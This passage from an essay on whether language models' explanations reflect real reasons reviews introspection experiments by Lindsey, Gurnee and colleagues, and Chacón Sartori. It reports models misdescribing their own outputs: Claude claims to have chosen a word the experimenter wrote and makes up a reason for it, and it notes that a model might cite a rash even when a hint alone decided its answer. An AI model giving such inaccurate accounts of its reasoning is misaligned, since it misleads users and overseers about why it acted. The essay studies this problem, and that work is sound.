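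In the successful trials, the model detected the injection when someone reading only the conversation could not have, because the text contained no clue until the model mentioned the thought. But it failed in about four out of five trials, and an experimenter measuring its activations would have detected the injection every time. Lindsey also warns that the model may have made up further details, such as that a thought felt intrusive.

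A report such as "there is a thought about dust" expresses a second-order belief but not an explanatory one, because it doesn't explain why the model believes anything.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model to explain its answer. He shows Claude a sentence and asks what word comes to mind, but writes the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asks whether Claude meant to say that, it usually says it was an accident. In other trials, he adds the pattern for "bread" to the activations from the earlier sentence. Claude is then more likely to claim that it meant to say the word. Adding the pattern after the reply doesn't have this effect, so Claude seems to use its earlier state, and not just the text, to judge whether it meant to say the word.

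The model's report depends on an earlier state, which is impressive, but it misdescribes what produced the reply. The model claims to have chosen a word that the experimenter wrote, and it makes up a reason why bread came to mind.

The same method could test explanations of a diagnosis. An experimenter could write "B" in the model's place and ask the model why it gave that answer. If the model cited the rash, it would be explaining an answer it never gave. The medical claim in its explanation could still be true, and the model could still believe it.

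### Words that a model is ready to say

If models can report some of their internal states and not others, it would help to know which. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed an answer in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measure how a small change in a model's activations would affect what it goes on to write. For each layer ℓ of the model, they calculate

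*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the activations at layer ℓ and token *t*, and *t′* is that token or any later one. The average is over a thousand prompts. Applying the result to the activations at some point in a conversation gives a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, these are words that such activations generally make the model ready to produce, whether or not it is about to produce them.

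When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the list of active words included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the reply. Only a few such words are strongly active at once, and most of the model's processing does not involve them. When the researchers suppressed these words, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

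This method might help explain why a model leaves out a hint. Suppose a researcher finds the word "professor" on the list as the model settles on B. The model could then probably have mentioned him, and we can ask why it didn't. If the hint changes the answer but no related word appears, the hint may have influenced the answer in a way that the model can't report. Keeling would then have grounds to call the hint a mere cause and not a reason. But the authors say that the method captures only part of what they are looking for, so a missing word is weak evidence.

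Even a clear result wouldn't show that the model had either of the beliefs in question. A model could have "professor" available without believing that the professor influenced its answer. Finding both "rash" and "reaction" on the list wouldn't show that the model takes one to support the other. In its basic form, the method identifies single tokens, whereas a belief that one thing supports another is about a relation between them.

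Another experiment bears more closely on the supporting belief. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state certain ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better in uninterrupted conversations, although they hadn't trained it on that behaviour. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared on its lists in these conversations, and removing them largely reversed the improvement.

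So what a model would say about its principles can affect what it does when nobody asks. What it would say about evidence might have a similar effect. If developers trained a model to say, when interrupted, that a rash after a new drug is a sign of a drug reaction, the rash might come to have more influence on its diagnoses. The supporting belief would then play part of the role that Ye requires. The model's explanations could still be inaccurate, because it might learn to cite the rash even when the hint alone had determined the answer.

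### Chacón Sartori on actions and explanations

Chacón Sartori ran two experiments and concluded that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing. In both, a model received measurements, proposed a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose a change, got the result and tried again. He mainly used Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check.

In the first experiment, the model chose among 12 ways of telling a compiler to speed up a program. It could see only rough indicators of the processor's activity, such as how often the data the processor needed was missing from its fast memory. In the second, the model chose among 24 changes to the training of a small image classifier and could see directly how well the training was going.

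An action counted as a success if it improved performance. An explanation counted as a success if the measurement it mentioned changed as the model had predicted. The last two columns of this table are not in his paper but follow from his rates:

| | Successful actions | Successful explanations | Both successful, at least | Both successful, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 72% | 41% | 13% | 41% |
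| Training | 60% | 90% | 50% | 60% |

In the compiler task, 72 per cent of the actions succeeded and 41 per cent of the explanations did, so at least 31 per cent of the actions succeeded without a successful explanation. In one case, the model proposed processing several numbers at once so that less data would be missing from fast memory. The program ran up to about 1.3 per cent faster, but the rate of missing data hardly changed. Chacón Sartori is right that the model's success wasn't due to its having correctly explained what would happen.

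But the model may still have chosen the change because it expected less data to be missing. Someone who takes an umbrella because a forecast wrongly predicted rain has still taken it for a reason, even if they end up using it as a sunshade.

His example from the training task is even less convincing as a failure of basing. The model correctly diagnosed that a change of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the classifier's weights, had made the training unstable. It then capped the size of the adjustments, but this didn't help, and the classifier's error on new images rose from 0.77 to 1.17. Yet a cap is an obvious response to adjustments that are too large, so the model may well have chosen it because of the diagnosis. A doctor who correctly diagnoses an infection and prescribes an antibiotic that fails has still prescribed it because of the diagnosis.

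The overall rates also can't show whether the explanations led to the actions. Even if successful actions and successful explanations had always occurred together, some third thing might have caused both.

He also argues that if the model's choices were based on accumulated evidence, they should improve as it sees more. When he showed the model its last five attempts, 33.3 per cent of its actions succeeded, but when he showed it ten, only 20 per cent did. He doesn't explain why both rates are so far below the 72 per cent in his main experiment. In any case, a person can base a decision on a long list of results and still be confused by it. Turri's example of the jurors showed that believing for a reason is different from using the reason well.

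The explanations that Chacón Sartori scores are about the compiler or the training run. "This change will help because it reduces missing data" is close to a supporting belief, since it explains why a measurement favours an action. His scoring tests whether such claims are true, but not whether the model believes them or whether they influenced what it did.

He could test this influence by giving the model false measurements. If it reads that almost no data is missing from fast memory and still proposes the same change, the measurement probably had little influence on its choice. If it proposes something else, the measurement did influence its choice, whether or not the model was right about how the processor works.
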